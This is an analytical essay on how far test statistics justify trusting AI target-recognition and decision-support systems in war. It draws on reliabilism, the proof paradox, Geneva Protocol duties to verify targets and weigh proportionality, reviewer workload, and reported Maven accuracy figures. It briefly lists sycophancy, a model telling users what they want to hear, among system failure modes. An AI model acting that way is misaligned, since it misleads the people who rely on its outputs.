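The same worry applies to software that scores people as likely fighters. People decided who counted as a fighter in the training data, and a good test result shows only that the software reproduces those decisions. But Durán's verdict is hard to reconcile with his own definition. If the network classified new people correctly 95% of the time, it would produce true outputs most of the time, whether or not a theory explained why. The missing theory is better seen as a reason to doubt that the result would hold for new people, and Durán himself wonders whether it would hold for a larger and more diverse set of photographs.

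He also points out that an algorithm may be reliable in one place only. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors. (The doctors may not always have been right, so this measures agreement, not accuracy.)

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, raises the main objection to computational reliabilism. It discusses an earlier version of the theory with four safeguards. Two of them, a history of successful use and the trust of experts, work only in a field that already has settled standards for judging a model's outputs. Machine learning tends to upset those standards. For example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what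 it should provide, a way of telling how far a model deserves belief.

This objection is even stronger in war. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had cancer, but a force may never learn who was in a house it destroyed, and its history of successful use may consist largely of strikes whose reported success nobody contradicted. Durán also concedes that he can't say how to weigh conflicting indicators, such as an excellent test result and a sceptical panel of experts. His list is still useful to a buyer, who can ask a vendor for each item, but it doesn't give a commander a way to judge when the evidence is sufficient.

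Medical trials can test things that nobody fully understands. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial in which researchers randomly divided about 80,000 women attending breast screening into two groups. In one group, two people read each scan, and in the other, a person read it with the help of AI. Initial results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the staff who had AI. The trial measured how well a person and a program performed together, which is closer to what a commander needs to know than how well the program performs alone.

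### A system, a task, a setting and a user

Wood (2024) argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that nobody can say how reliable any weapon is without saying what it is for, where it will be used and who will use it. Even a rifle has no single jam rate. It may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps clearing sand from the rifle may also achieve a goal with it more reliably in the desert than an untrained person does in a laboratory.

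Wood's other example is the anti-radiation missile, which attacks radar stations and jammers. It generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and can't tell military sources from civilian ones. Someone who fires it where both are present may destroy a civilian transmitter. Wood says the missile is still reliable in the sense of being predictable, and that the fault lies with the people who used it in the wrong place.

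Wood and Buijsman agree that one overall figure isn't enough, but Wood puts much more weight on the user's skill. His examples make that skill look easier to acquire than it is with a trained model. The marine can see the sand and knows what it does to a rifle, and the missile follows a rule simple enough for a competent crew to foresee its mistakes. An officer usually can't see which detail of a picture will mislead an image classifier. Wood replies that opaque things can be dependable too. He gives the example of combat dogs, and notes that a dog's owner can often predict behaviour that would surprise a stranger. The owner has learned to do this by watching the dog. Officers could learn to predict a model's behaviour in a similar way, but only if they regularly found out which of its flags had been right.

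### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

Some legal philosophers think a high probability of guilt can be inadequate for a conviction even when nobody disputes the number. In a standard example of the proof paradox, 100 prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard and one refuses to join in. No evidence shows which one refused. Prosecutors charge Jones, one of the prisoners. The probability that he took part is 99%, but many people feel a court should not convict him. If a witness testified that she saw Jones hit the guard, the court might well convict, even though witnesses are probably wrong more than 1% of the time.

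Reliabilism doesn't obviously explain the difference. Someone who believes of each prisoner in the yard that he took part will be right 99 times in 100. A reliabilist can either accept that the belief about Jones is justified and say that a conviction requires something more, or look for a reason why this process doesn't justify the belief.

A similar contrast can arise when a system that scores people as likely fighters gives 0.9 to both a baker and a mechanic in the same town. The baker gets his score because he is young, lives in a street with many fighters and has two cousins among them. The mechanic gets his because a drone filmed him carrying rockets to a launch site on three nights. If the score is well calibrated for men like the baker and for men like the mechanic, so that 90% of each group are fighters, is the case against the baker as good as the case against the mechanic?

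Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that evidence against a person must have the right causal connection to what the person did. The witness's testimony that Jones hit the guard has this connection, because she saw him do it. So does the film of the mechanic, which exists because of what he did at the launch site, but the baker would have the same street and cousins whether or not he fought. Critics reply that the statistics about the yard also depend a little on what Jones did, because only 98 prisoners would have taken part if he had refused too. Thomson's supporters therefore have to say which causal connections are strong enough. Some evidence against suspected fighters is harder to classify. A fighter may change phone numbers to avoid being tracked, but, as in the Gaza example, a new number may also belong to a civilian.

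David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that the missing element is sensitivity, called counterfactual sensitivity here to distinguish it from the share of real targets that a system flags. A belief is sensitive in this sense if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. If Jones had been innocent, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the figures for the yard would have looked much the same. If the mechanic were not a fighter, there would probably be no film of him with rockets. If the baker were not a fighter, he would still have the same address and cousins, and the system would give him the same score.

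A system can have high specificity and still have this problem. Suppose the prison is in a town with 9,900 other people, all innocent. The rule "convict everyone who was in the yard" clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, a specificity of 99.99%, but it can't distinguish Jones from the man who refused. A system for finding fighters could likewise achieve high specificity by clearing children, the elderly and people in quiet districts, and still be unable to tell which young men in the baker's street are fighters.

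Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should value this property because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a court will convict every prisoner in the yard, a prisoner gains nothing by refusing to attack. Likewise, the baker can't make himself safer by staying out of the fighting if his score depends on his relatives. The strength of this argument depends on how much people know about the system, and many people have other reasons not to fight. But it gives a force a practical reason to care what a score is based on.

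The philosopher Martin Smith has a third explanation, which he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if we would need an explanation should the claim turn out to be false despite the evidence. If the witness accused Jones and he is innocent, something must have gone wrong; perhaps she lied, or the light was bad. If the only evidence against him is the number of attackers, his innocence needs no explanation, because one of the 100 had to be innocent. The same is true if the baker turns out to be a civilian, because he is then the one in ten. If the mechanic turns out to be a civilian, we would want to know whether somebody forced him to carry the rockets or the analysts confused him with another man.

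On this last test the score of 0.9 fails for both men, since a calibrated score of 0.9 implies that one in ten men with that score is not a fighter. The film of the mechanic passes. On all three explanations, the case against the mechanic is stronger because of the evidence behind his score. An officer who sees only two scores of 0.9 can't tell which one belongs to the mechanic.

The comparison with a courtroom has limits. Courts punish people for what they have done, while armed forces attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, and waiting for better evidence may get soldiers or civilians killed. On the other hand, a convicted prisoner can appeal, which is impossible for someone killed in a strike.

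### Is all evidence statistical?

A common reply to the paradox is that all evidence is statistical in the end. A witness is worth hearing only because people are generally good at recognising and remembering what they see. A judge who refuses bail because the accused has no job also relies on a generalisation, probably an untested one. Courts even accept DNA "cold hits", in which the police find a suspect by searching a database and the case rests largely on how rare the DNA profile is.

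The reply is right that the case against Jones can't be wrong just because it uses statistics, but it doesn't follow that all statistical evidence is equally good. DNA has a causal link to the person who left it, and someone who was never at the scene would almost certainly not have matched. DNA evidence is more of a problem for Smith, because an innocent person's chance match is only a coincidence, and such coincidences are to be expected in a large enough database.

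One can also defend relying on the statistics by pointing to the results. Convicting all 100 prisoners produces one wrong verdict, while acquitting them all produces 99. The innocent man suffers no more than he would if a mistaken witness had sent him to prison. If following the scores killed fewer civilians than following human analysts, and let no more fighters escape, a force would need a very good reason to follow the analysts. The paradox still gives the force a reason to look for case-level evidence about the baker before acting.

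Another reply is that an AI output is often based on evidence about the individual case. When a vision model flags a truck, light from that truck produced the picture, and a different vehicle would have produced a different one. That makes the model more like the witness than like the figures for the yard. How closely it resembles the witness depends on what it has learned. Grote and colleagues describe shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that happen to accompany the right answer in its training data, such as notes in the margins of medical images. If a military classifier had learned to associate a certain kind of dirt road with military trucks, it would also flag a farmer's truck on that road, and the flag would depend on the road even though the picture showed the individual truck.

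The last reply is that people constantly trust one another on their record. If a commander can accept the word of an experienced analyst without checking every pixel, the reply goes, he can also accept the output of a program with a better record. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) discusses an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a program that is right in 990. The two give different answers about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. For a reliabilist who looks only at error rates, the program's answer is better justified.

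Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that whether a system's reliability justifies belief in one of its outputs depends on what kinds of errors it makes, as well as how often it makes them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should make us less confident that even Roger's correct beliefs about cubes are well justified. People usually make familiar kinds of mistakes, so their colleagues know roughly what to look out for. But a trained model can make what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors, which seem absurd to people and result from details that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant.

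This argument gives good reason to examine a model's errors as well as count them, but little reason to prefer the oncologist. The patient wants the right treatment, and the program gets it wrong a fifth as often. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that it is hard to justify replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one just because the second model's errors are less strange. They also say it isn't clear whether a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong. A flag on a building is such an answer, and it looks the same on the screen whether the system has mistaken a similar store for a weapons store or a water tank for a rocket launcher. If a human analyst reports a launcher on the roof, the officer can ask her what it looked like and has reason to wait if she answers poorly.

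## What the law of war and military judgement require of each decision

An officer who doubts an AI system's flag on a target can question an analyst, send a drone for a second look, or wait. The law of war sometimes requires one of these steps, and it also requires states to examine new weapons before issuing them. A good test record can help a state show that it may issue a system, but it does much less to show that an officer may attack a particular building.

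### Approving a system and approving an attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapon review. They can dispute whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, because such software isn't obviously a weapon, though it may well be part of a method of warfare.

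Other articles apply to each attack. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one under Article 50, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

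The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among the states that have not ratified the protocol. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, still requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and respect proportionality. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify targets probably customary too, in both civil wars and wars between states.

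The presumption of civilian status is less settled. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained this presumption. In July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. States also disagree about whether custom requires weapon reviews, but the United States has conducted them under its own policy since the 1970s.

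### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, poses ten questions about AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. He asks whether a state may rely on good test results if the system might have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons and might later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

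A model that has learned a shortcut, like the dirt road in the earlier example, could do this. If it identifies rocket launchers by the camouflage nets that one enemy brigade hangs over them, it may pass a test on pictures of that brigade and fail when a brigade that doesn't use those nets takes over the sector. Testers can check for this fault by adding pictures of launchers without nets and nets without launchers, but only if they have thought of nets as a possible shortcut.

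Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set thresholds for different uses, depending on what the system does and what happens if it fails. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and most uses of force a high or very high score. No test could establish a ten, because a system that makes no mistakes in a long run of trials could still fail later.

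He also wants testers to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will handle in use, and to check that it reliably warns the operator when it malfunctions. His most demanding requirement is a complete list of everything that could make the system perform badly, including hacking, corrupted software, bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Nobody can write such a list for a trained model, because it would have to include cues that nobody has noticed, like the net. Test results can still justify issuing a system, but the state needs some reason to think that whatever produced those results will also be present in the field.

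Commanders can't repeat this work. According to Boothby, they may assume that a system their state has issued is lawful, within any limits set by the weapon review or by the document describing the system's intended use. He applies this to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

In effect, the reviewer chooses a reference class, and the document states the limits of that class for the officer. If the document permits the system only for daylight video of open country, an officer looking at a truck beside an apartment block at dusk can no longer make Boothby's assumption. If the truck is in open country at noon, the officer may lawfully use the system, but Article 57 still requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify that this particular truck is military.

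### How certain a reasonable commander must be

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances with the information reasonably available at the time. In its 2003 judgment in the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied such a test to expected civilian casualties. A commander who makes a reasonable mistake may therefore have acted lawfully, while one who recklessly bombs a house may have broken the law even if it turns out to contain weapons. Performance figures count correct outcomes, so they don't measure how many decisions were lawful.

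No treaty sets a percentage for how certain the commander must be. Wolf comes close to saying one is needed. He points out that anyone who classifies people by indirect signs can only conclude that a person is probably a target, so somebody has to decide what probability is enough. He wants commanders to quantify wrongly flagged civilians and missed targets and balance one against the other.

There is a good argument for setting a figure for the confidence a strike requires. A commander who refuses to name one still strikes at some level of confidence, and nobody can check whether that level stays the same from one strike to the next. The figure can vary by target, rising with the harm a mistake would do. Without a figure, it is also hard to say what counts as doubt. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 leaves a 1% chance of error, so if any doubt triggered the presumption of civilian status,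 nobody could attack on such a score.

One objection to requiring a set percentage is that the probability depends on the chosen reference class, so a commander could often meet the requirement by choosing a convenient one. A more serious objection is that Article 57 requires an officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, however high the probability already is. Suppose an officer is 95% sure that a building is a weapons store and could spend two minutes phoning a liaison office that keeps a list of clinics. If the officer orders the strike without calling, the officer has not met that duty. Another officer who has made every feasible check and is still only 70% sure has met it, but may have to hold fire because of the remaining doubt.

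A force could therefore sensibly forbid strikes below a certain probability, but it could not lawfully waive all further checks just because the probability was high.

### Verification in stages

Wolf's main proposal is to apply the duty to verify to every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. He illustrates it with press reports about two Israeli systems, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", without assuming that the reports are accurate. He distinguishes three stages:

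- Legal qualification is the decision about who or what may lawfully be attacked, such as the active members of a certain armed group.
- Classification is the decision that a particular person or object belongs to that class.
- Identification and location establish that the person or building about to come under attack is the one that somebody classified as a target.

Care at one stage can't make up for carelessness at another. In one of Wolf's examples, a force investigates a factory thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, commanders then order them to bomb from very high altitude. From there the pilots can't distinguish the factory from similar civilian ones, and they hit the wrong one.

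Most of his proposals concern classification. Software could in principle detect the fact that makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, but it usually relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is a good proxy in many wars between states. When fighters wear civilian clothes, developers may combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of address. In Wolf's hypothetical example, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of being a fighter. The probability may fall to 80% or 75% with nine signs, and to 70% with eight. Requiring all ten spares more civilians but misses fighters who show only some of the signs.

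As a first precaution, he recommends measuring how often the chosen proxies pick out civilians. If he is right, a force may be legally obliged to produce an aggregate performance statistic, because without one it can't tell whether the method distinguishes civilians well enough to be lawful or whether further checks are worthwhile. A check that halves the share of wrong flags would spare ten people in every hundred flagged from misclassification if 20% of flags are wrong, but only one in 200 if 1% are wrong.

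Wolf thinks a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or escaped targets. The more usual definition of feasible is "practicable or practically possible", considering both humanitarian and military circumstances. Wolf's definition is easier to apply if the force has figures for these benefits and disadvantages. A force that never finds out whom it has killed lacks those figures, but its failure to count should not release it from the duty to take precautions.

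He also uses "false positives" in two ways. He defines their rate as the share of non-targets that the system flags, but in his examples it is the share of flags that are wrong. The drone system that looked for 100 military vehicles among 10,000 flagged 5% of the non-targets, and about 85% of its flags were wrong. Any legal standard that limits false positives therefore has to specify which rate it limits.

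A person reviewing a target proposed by the software can apply a test that the software hasn't used, or can look at the data and judge whether the proposal seems plausible. Lavender's operators reportedly checked only that the proposed target was male. If five of every hundred wrongly flagged people were women, even a perfect check would leave the other 95 on the list.

### Why proportionality is not a sum

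Verification concerns questions of fact, which have a correct answer even if nobody can find it in time. Proportionality also requires a judgement about how much civilian harm is too much. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to a calculation and leave out the ethical deliberation and legal reasoning it needs. She sees AI as the latest step in a long trend towards quantification that includes casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices.

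One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US military strike needed approval from a higher command. It was meant to settle who had to decide, not how many deaths were lawful. But a commander who may approve up to ten deaths can easily start to treat nine as acceptable, even if a small change of timing would avoid them all. The cut-off had disappeared from American doctrine by 2018.

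A commander might have to decide on two strikes, each of which would probably kill five civilians living nearby. One would destroy a launcher about to fire on a crowded base, and the other would destroy a truck carrying blankets for enemy troops. A reasonable commander could approve the first but would have to reject the second. A program could make this distinction only if somebody had already assigned values to the launcher and the blankets and decided how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths. The legal judgement would then consist largely of those choices.

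Casualty estimates also omit some harm. An estimate may include the people in the blast area but not the families who lose their water supply when the strike cuts a pipe. Dorsey's case is weaker against using numbers as evidence, which she doesn't rule out. To judge whether harm would be excessive, a commander needs to know roughly how many people are in the building, and an algorithm may estimate this better than a person. Recording the estimate also lets the force compare it with the actual harm after the strike and check whether its estimates are consistently too low.

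A target-recognition system's accuracy does not help an officer comply with this part of the law. Even if the system always identified weapons stores correctly, the officer would still have to find out who lived next door.

### What a person is supposed to notice

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They therefore dispute the common view that these systems are mere aids because a person makes the final decision.

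American policy on autonomy in weapons also relies on human judgement. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every attack. Because it governs weapon systems, it may not cover a separate program that only recommends targets.

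Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, try to explain what a person contributes to decisions made with such systems. They draw on Aristotle's idea that a person of good character and experience sees what a situation calls for without applying a rule. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing. The law usually permits an attack on him, but many soldiers have hesitated to shoot in such cases. In another example, a system flags a man as a threat, but a guard who watches the video sees that he is unarmed.

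The guard corrects a factual error that better software might have avoided. The example of the bathing soldier instead raises the question of whether to kill someone who is a lawful target, and no test of target recognition measures how well anyone answers that.

Wood and Rebera give two reasons to doubt that machines can have this human sensitivity. The stronger is that nobody can train a targeting system on every circumstance that might bear on a decision to kill. Unusual circumstances are rare in any training set, but a person may notice that a wedding is taking place without looking for one. The weaker reason is that the sensitivity can't be codified, because if it could be, engineers could and probably would have built it into the machines. Even if it can't be codified, a machine might learn it from examples, as trained models learn to recognise a truck in a photograph although nobody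 can write down the rules for doing so.

They also describe judgement as a limited resource. Fatigue and stress use it up, rest restores it, and an experienced commander uses less of it on each decision than a novice does. They conclude that a commander should avoid opaque systems by default, but consider using one when her judgement would otherwise run out before she had made the decisions that matter. For example, a commander facing a growing attack might let a system intercept incoming missiles and drones by itself so that she can concentrate on decisions that put civilians at risk.

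This is a sensible way to divide the work, but Wood and Rebera add that someone who delegates tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, and that having more left means they delegated too much. A commander who followed this rule would have little judgement in reserve for an unexpected attack late at night. She would also need to know how tired she is, which tired people judge badly. And if a program is better than a rested commander at finding civilians in a picture, she should use it in the morning too. Wood and Rebera do make an exception for systems that clearly improve results, but that exception is hard to reconcile with their rule about using up almost all of one's judgement.

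### Plans that have no right answer

Somebody could check whether an image classifier's answer was right. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is a suitable standard for a system that identifies vehicles but a poor one for a system that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. The best available plan may still fail, and a plan based on wrong reasoning may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no such answer.

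For mysteries, he proposes assessing how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures "fits" the operational environment. Representational fit is good if the arrangement detects the relevant information and presents it clearly. Inferential fit requires plausible explanations that suit the context and don't rest on accidental correlations. Adaptive fit means that those explanations lead to timely decisions and that the staff and the system revise them when new evidence arrives.

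Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), the longer study behind the article, opens with an example. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. The staff suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as an air-defence battery. They look for radio signals and supply movements that would support either explanation, and the model updates its assessment as reports come in. The model's past accuracy at labelling vehicles would be of little help in judging which explanation is right.

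The staff officer's question about the weapons store is a puzzle, so reliability is still the right standard for that part of the decision. But the law also requires judgements about mysteries. An object can be a military objective because of its purpose, which lawyers understand as its intended future use, and proportionality depends on the advantage and harm that the commander expects. A system might recognise bridges very well but be unable to predict whether the enemy will use a particular bridge next week.

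It is less clear how to measure fit. If commanders judge it by their impression of how well things are going, the biases that distort their other judgements will distort this one. Pfaff himself warns in the longer study that trusting a model because its output agrees with experience can reinforce such biases. If commanders instead judge fit by how often their explanations turned out to be right, they are again relying on a record of past performance, though of the whole team and not just the software.

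Pfaff also takes up the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose one system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of the errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. A more accurate system is wrong in 3% of cases, but its users have relaxed and catch 20% of the errors, so errors get through in 2.4% of cases. If they still caught half, the figure would be 1.5%. The more accurate system is therefore more dangerous only if attention drops far enough, and measuring that drop requires experiments with people.

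### Reviewers make mistakes too

All these proposals rely on people whose own error rates are often unknown. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, and probably more of them as war gets faster. He thinks the important difference is that others can identify, understand and learn from a human error, while it may be impossible to find out what went wrong inside an AI system.

An analyst who mistook a water tank for a launcher may not know why, and may never learn that she was wrong. Engineers can give a model the same picture again, changing one detail at a time to see when its answer changes. They can't do this with an analyst, because she remembers the picture. But an analyst can explain what other information she considered, and a court can hold her responsible.

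A reviewer improves on the software's precision by rejecting a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones. At the 73% precision of the staff officer's system, 730 of every 1,000 flags are right and 270 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 70% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones approves 657 real targets and 81 false ones, which raises precision to 89%. A reviewer who rejects half of all flags at random also reduces wrongful strikes, but precision stays at 73% and half of the real targets are missed.

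A force could measure reviewers' performance by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. The result would be another aggregate statistic, with the same limits as the software's. It would provide little evidence of how well reviewers notice rare circumstances, because the testers would have to think of those circumstances first. But without a test like this, a claim that human judgement makes the system safe has even less support than a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy.

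### The cost of half an hour

A force with enough reviewers can examine each target carefully even when there are many, though officials may object that this takes too long. If a force considers 1,000 targets a day and one person spends 30 minutes on each, the work takes 500 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, the force needs about 63 people, each reviewing 16 targets per shift. If two people must check every target independently, it needs 125. At the rate of the 2026 Iran campaign, roughly 340 targets a day, about seven reviewers on duty at any time would be enough for a single check of each target.

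These are small numbers for a force that can find the aircraft, crews and munitions to strike 1,000 targets a day. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", such a force would have trouble arguing that it couldn't spare the reviewers, provided that they caught a reasonable share of the errors. But if the system produced 1,000 recommendations an hour and the staff wanted to review them all as they arrived, 500 people would have to work at once, and the force would probably have to discard most recommendations unread or slow the system down.

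The daily average also doesn't show which cases are urgent. Targets don't arrive evenly, and a mobile launcher may fire and leave within the half hour. A force can keep a faster procedure for such targets, but it needn't rush the review of a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. The half hour is also useful only if reviewers can see evidence the software hasn't used, such as a report that a clinic moved into the building last week.

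## What test results show and how far they carry into the field

The number of wrong flags the reviewers have to catch depends on how the software performs against the targets of the current war. A force has to estimate that performance from tests on other targets, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those targets resemble the current ones.

### From stored pictures to the firing range

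Armed forces test a system in stages. Later stages are usually more realistic, but each case costs more, so testers get fewer of them.

Developers first test a model on labelled pictures they held back from training. With thousands of these, they can measure its error rate precisely, but only for pictures like the ones they collected. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said in 2021 that if a gunner needed a 90% success rate on flash cards to qualify, he couldn't imagine an algorithm failing to beat that. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a model may beat a gunner at flash cards but reply that finding a target in combat is a different task, with dirt on the lens and an enemy who is hiding. They also cite research in which models did worse on new pictures from the same source as the old ones, while people did equally well on both.

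Testers can use simulation to stage scenes that are rare or dangerous in reality and to change one thing at a time, such as the thickness of fog. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. The results carry over only if the simulated scenes resemble real ones in the details that matter to the model, and nobody knows exactly which details those are. If developers train and test a model on pictures from the same simulator, the test can't reveal the simulator's mistakes.

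Field trials test AI with real sensors, weather and radio links. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) describes an exercise in which F-35 aircraft were to drop two live bombs on range targets that an AI tool had selected. The exercise was part of the Scarlet Dragon series, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to develop the Maven Smart System, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Such a trial can show that a detection reaches the pilot with the right coordinates. It provides almost no information about error rates, since even two correct selections would rule out only failure rates above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

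Browne and Bailey criticise the Pentagon's scale for grading new technology, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). An AI model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A model that recognises trucks in one desert may not recognise them in the next, whereas a radio that works in the first will probably work in the second.

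In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system on realistic missions, ideally against people who play the enemy. This is the only stage at which testers measure what the troops and the software achieve together. A National Academies study for the Air Force points out that users will compare the system with what they had before AI, so testers should also test the old method. In the United States, a Pentagon office oversees this work, and Hegseth has halved its staff, according to a March 2026 Brennan Center report relayed by SoylentNews.

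Testers of older weapons can save effort by drawing on past experience. Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave the example of radar at a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Engineers have improved radar in small steps for 80 years and know fairly well which conditions to test. They have no such record for AI, and Frase proposed that military programmes pool their test results and data from systems in use.

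### What the Maven figures count

The most widely repeated recognition figures for a military AI system come from *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*, a Bloomberg podcast episode of 28 February 2024. It reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven is right closer to 60%. Experts told the reporter Katrina Manson that Maven's rate could drop to 30% when there was snow or cloud in the picture, or when the software searched for a new type of object.

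When Military Times repeated the figures in March 2026, it gave 60% as Maven's overall accuracy at identifying "objects" and attributed the numbers to Pentagon data. The podcast's comparison was about tanks, and it didn't say how many pictures the test used, when the test took place, or where the 84% and the 60% came from.

It is also unclear what the figures of 84% for soldiers and 60% for Maven measure. The natural reading is sensitivity, meaning that soldiers find 84 of every 100 real tanks and Maven finds 60. Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so the figures don't help an officer who wants to know whether a flagged vehicle is a tank. Software that missed 40% of tanks but never flagged anything else would be a reliable source of targets but a poor guide to whether a road was clear. The precision of the figures also depends on the number of pictures tested. If Maven found 30 tanks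 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 46% to 72%. If it found 600 out of 1,000, the interval would be 57% to 63%.

Even if both rates are sensitivities, they don't show that the force should do without Maven. Suppose the soldiers and the software miss tanks independently of each other. If both search every picture and one detection is enough, together they find about 94% of the tanks, but they also produce both sets of false flags. If the soldiers look only at what Maven has flagged, they find about 50%, fewer than either would find alone. Tanks that are hard for one to detect are often hard for the other, so the real numbers would be closer together, but how a staff uses the software could still matter more than the gap between 84% and 60%.

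In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that Maven's developers had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. Accuracy collapsed when they took algorithms that worked in desert conditions to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, and it collapsed again in Ukraine in 2022. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which describes the software's first weeks in the Middle East, gives an older and more favourable figure.

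| Setting | What the software had to find | Reported rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, around December 2017 | People, vehicles and types of building in drone video | about 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Philippines | Objects against a green background | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Military objects, including tanks in snow | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
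| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | Tanks | about 60% | Bloomberg |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks, places and versions of the software all differ. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, so even a correct figure is soon out of date. Manson's interviews contain no newer overall rate. She told The Wire China that the software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that its accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". NGA's claim that its models match or beat people may refer to later versions or easier tasks.

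### The missiles seen from above

A US Air Force test from 2021 is the standard example of a recogniser that failed when the view changed. Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its 13 December news digest. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%, and he blamed the training data.

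The 90% is the program's own confidence, though many retellings treat it as the accuracy from which the program fell to 25%. Defense One reports that the program did well under perfect conditions but gives no rate for them, so the size of the fall is unknown. Military Times places the 25% in "real conditions", though it came from a test. It is also uncertain how much of the failure was due to the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed as well. The Air Force would have had to change each of these three things separately to find out.

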